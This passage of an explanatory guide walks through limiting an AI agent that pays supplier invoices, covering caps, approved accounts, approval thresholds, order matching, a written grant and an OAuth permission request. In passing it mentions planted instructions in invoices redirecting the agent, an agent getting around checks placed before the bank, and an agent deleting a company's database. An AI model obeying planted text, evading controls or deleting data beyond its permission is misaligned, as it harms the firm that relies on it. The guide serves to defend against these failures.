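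The company should also name one person who answers for each agent, much as a minister answers to Parliament for decisions made by officials. That person needs the power to change the agent's permissions and to stop it. Otherwise, the company may blame an employee who clicked "approve" on a request they had no time to read, while the settings that caused the mistake stay the same.

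## A worked example: an AI agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm with £80,000 in its bank account wants an AI agent to take over paying its invoices. It normally pays 60 invoices a month to 25 known suppliers, at an average of £400 each, for a monthly total of £24,000. The situation is realistic. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that companies such as Ramp and Mercury are giving AI agents corporate cards to pay vendors.

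The owner tells the agent to "manage our supplier payments" and gives it a token with full payment scope, which the bank will accept for any payment to any account. The agent could send anyone the £80,000 in the account, plus whatever customers pay in while the token still works. One invoice containing planted instructions could be enough to lose it all, so the owner adds limits one at a time and works out the worst loss after each.

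### Limiting the amount

The firm's largest invoice in the past year was £2,850, so the owner caps each payment at £3,000. The cap would stop the agent from adding a zero and paying £4,000 on a £400 invoice. But 26 payments of £3,000 and one of £2,000 would empty the account. At one payment every two seconds, that would take less than a minute.

The owner also needs to cap the monthly total. Last year's busiest month came to £28,400, so a £30,000 cap leaves a little room and reduces the worst loss from £80,000 to £30,000. A £25,000 cap would reduce it further, but would have blocked genuine payments in the busiest month.

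How much the agent can spend under a monthly limit depends on how the bank counts a month. Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents* sets out a UK format for variable recurring payments, in which a customer agrees to limits once and another company then starts payments within them. A monthly limit can follow the calendar or run from the date of consent. Suppose the owner issues a 30-day grant on 16 November with a monthly limit of £30,000. If the limit follows the calendar, the bank reduces it to £15,000 for the second half of November and allows the full £30,000 from 1 December, so the agent could spend £45,000 in 30 days. If the month runs from 16 November, the limit for those 30 days is £30,000.

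The simplest solution is to set one limit of £30,000 for the whole grant and end the grant after 30 days. A monthly cap of £30,000 with no end date would allow £360,000 a year. The owner should compare the bank statement with the invoices before renewing the grant, because each renewal allows the agent to pay out another £30,000.

### Limiting the recipients

Next, the owner restricts payments to a list of the 25 suppliers' bank accounts. The list has to contain account numbers, since anyone can put a supplier's name on an invoice. The agent can't edit the list. If it receives an email with new bank details for a supplier, it has to forward the email to the owner, who calls the supplier on a number the firm already has.

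The worst loss is still £30,000, but a thief would now need control of a supplier's account to collect it. If the agent overpays a supplier by mistake, the firm can usually get a refund or a deduction from the next bill.

An Open Banking consent can name only one recipient's account, so the firm would need 25 consents. If each allowed £3,000 a month, together they would allow £75,000. The firm's own software would have to enforce the £30,000 total.

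### Requiring approval

In a typical month, four of the 60 invoices are above £1,000, and these four average £2,000. The owner decides to approve only these personally. At five minutes each, that takes 20 minutes a month instead of the five hours needed to approve all 60, and the owner is less likely to start approving invoices without reading them.

The threshold alone doesn't reduce the worst loss, because the agent could make 30 payments of £1,000 without asking anyone. The 56 smaller invoices normally total £16,000, so the owner also caps the total the agent can pay without approval at £18,000. The other £12,000 can leave the account only if the owner approves it.

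Surapani and colleagues would have a person approve every payment, because they consider payments, like deletions and external messages, to be high-consequence acts. That would be safer if the owner read all 60 requests carefully, but experience with approval prompts suggests that the owner would not. For small payments, a person can make the decision earlier, when the firm places the order.

### Matching payments to orders

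A purchase order records what the firm has agreed to buy and at what price. An employee approves each order, and the agent can't create or change one. Before each payment, software checks that the invoice matches an approved, unpaid order from the same supplier, that an employee has confirmed delivery, and that the invoice exceeds the order by no more than 5%. The 5% allows for delivery charges and small price changes.

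The main remaining risk is inflated or false invoices from known suppliers. If every supplier added 5%, the firm would lose £1,200 on £24,000 of orders. A supplier could also charge for goods it never sent if an employee carelessly confirmed the delivery.

| Limit added | Possible recipients | Most the agent can pay in 30 days without approval |
|---|---|---|
| None (full payment scope) | Anyone | £80,000 |
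| £3,000 per payment | Anyone | £80,000, in 27 payments |
| £30,000 in total | Anyone | £30,000 |
| Fixed supplier list | 25 suppliers | £30,000 |
| Approval above £1,000, and £18,000 in total without approval | 25 suppliers | £18,000 |
| Match to an approved order | Suppliers with unpaid orders | £16,800 in a typical month |

The last figure is the £16,000 of smaller orders plus 5%. Most of it is money the firm would owe anyway.

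Some bills, such as those for electricity, don't normally have an order to match. If the firm received ten of these a month and sent each to the owner, the owner would get 14 prompts a month instead of four. An employee can instead approve a recurring order in advance, such as up to £600 of electricity a month.

### Where the checks run

The bank can't see the firm's orders, so the firm puts its own payment service between the agent and the bank. The agent submits only an invoice number. The service looks up the amount and the supplier's account, runs the checks and sends the payment with a bank token that the agent can't read.

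Surapani and colleagues explain that one checkpoint is not enough, because the agent may find a way around a check that runs before a request reaches the bank. The owner should also set whatever limits the bank offers. If the bank offers only a full payment scope, the owner can open a separate account with no overdraft, put £30,000 in it each month and connect the agent only to that account.

The bank may not accept the arrangement. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, finds that the UK has no standard framework for consumers to delegate a wide range of financial acts to AI agents. Mills expects banks to make customers confirm each step when the banks can't tell who would bear a loss. PYMNTS (2026) reports in *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* that the authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated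 authority and accountability. Until that framework exists, the owner should ask the bank in writing whether it allows AI agents to make payments and who bears the loss if a payment goes wrong.

### The grant in words

The owner can now replace "manage our supplier payments" with this clause:

> 1. The AI agent may pay suppliers' invoices for goods and services that the firm has ordered and received. It has no other power over the firm's money.
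> 2. It may pay an invoice only if (a) the payment goes to the supplier's account on the approved list; (b) the invoice matches an approved, unpaid order and exceeds it by no more than 5%; (c) an employee has confirmed delivery; and (d) the payment is no more than £3,000.
> 3. It must obtain the owner's approval before paying any invoice above £1,000.
> 4. Its payments under this grant may not exceed £30,000 in total, or £18,000 without the owner's approval.
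> 5. It may not change this grant, the supplier list, an order or a delivery record, and may not pass its authority to any person or other AI agent.
> 6. The payment service must record every payment and refusal, with the time, the invoice, order and delivery numbers, the amount, the account, the rule it applied, any approval and the totals so far. The agent may not alter these records.
> 7. This grant ends at midnight on 2 February 2027, or earlier if the owner withdraws it.
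> 8. If the software settings differ from this grant, the narrower limit applies.

### The grant as a permission request

The same grant can take the form of a detailed OAuth request to the firm's payment service, modelled on the payment example in RFC 9396:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["urn:example:firm-payment-service"],
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
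    "supplierList": "approved-suppliers-version-12",
    "maximumIndividualAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "3000.00"},
    "maximumTotalAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "30000.00"},
    "approvalRequiredAbove": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "1000.00"},
    "maximumWithoutApproval": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "18000.00"},
    "requiredRecords": ["approved_order", "confirmed_delivery"],
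    "orderTolerancePercent": 5,
    "subDelegation": false,
    "validFrom": "2027-01-04T00:00:00Z",
    "validTo": "2027-02-02T23:59:59Z"
  }
]
```

The original example covers a single payment of a known amount. Sharma and colleagues object that single-payment requests bring back the need to confirm every step, so the example here sets limits for a month of payments.

The first three fields come from RFC 9396 (Lodderstedt and colleagues), and the firm's developer has to define the rest. The RFC requires the authorization server to refuse a request that contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. If the developer makes every limit a required field, a misspelled "validTo" will cause an error instead of creating a grant with no end date. The server must also return the permissions it granted, and the firm should compare them with its request.

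The supplier list has a version number because otherwise anyone who could edit the list could expand the agent's permissions without changing the grant. Adding a supplier creates version 13, which the agent can't use until the owner updates the grant.

### An urgent new supplier

One Friday afternoon the firm's freezer fails. A repair company the firm has never used wants £900 before it will send an engineer. The agent can't pay because the company is not on the list and there is no order, which makes this an under-grant.

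The agent should send the quotation to the owner and explain why it can't pay. An urgent request from a stranger is also a common form of fraud, so the owner finds the company's phone number independently and calls to check the account details. The owner then approves one payment of £900 to that account, and the approval expires at midnight. The firm doesn't add the company to its supplier list unless it decides to use the company again.

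In a draft internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, Zehavi (2026) proposes a way to automate part of this. A service that refuses a payment would reply with a description of the exact permission it needs, such as permission to pay €100 to a particular account. The host would pass this to the authorization server, which could ask the owner to approve it. If a new token also failed for the same reason, the host would have to stop trying.

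The owner would still have to make the phone call, because the account number in the reply could have come from a fraudulent invoice. The draft also lets a host reuse tokens it obtained in this way, so a token for a £900 payment might be used twice. The firm's payment service should cancel the token after one payment.

Suppose delays like this cost the firm £600 a year. The owner could avoid them by letting the agent pay any new supplier up to £1,000 without an order. But planted text could then trick the agent into sending strangers up to £18,000 before the grant expired. The change would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing that sum in a year were below one in 30, and the owner has no good way to know whether it is. Naming a deputy who can approve payments when the owner is away would avoid most of the delay at much less risk.

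### A checklist for judging someone else's grant

An auditor, a customer or a new manager may have to judge a grant someone else wrote. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools can start with traceable identities, software checks and logs, and add other protections as the system grows. If the agent can make payments or delete data, expiry dates and protected settings are also worth having from the start, since a single agent with a forgotten token deleted PocketOS's database.

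1. What is the most harm the agent could do with every permission it holds, including any credentials in files it can open? Could the organisation bear that loss?
2. Does the grant expressly name each power to pay, delete, send information outside, publish or create credentials, or does it rely on words like "manage"?
3. Can the agent change its own limits or instructions, or any list or record that those limits refer to?
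4. Could a stranger who had only the written grant identify an act that goes beyond it?
5. Which limits does software enforce, and can the agent reach the service by a route that avoids them?
6. How does each number compare with normal use over the past year?
7. May the agent pass on its authority? If so, what ensures that the recipient gets less?
8. What could the agent do in combination with other agents that share its files or messages?
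9. How many approval requests does each person receive, and has anyone tested whether they refuse a bad one?
10. When does the grant end, who can renew it, and has anyone practised withdrawing it?
11. Pick one recent act. Can the organisation trace it to a person, a task and the evidence the agent used?
12. What happens when the agent needs a permission it doesn't have?
13. Who answers for the agent, and can that person change its permissions and stop it?
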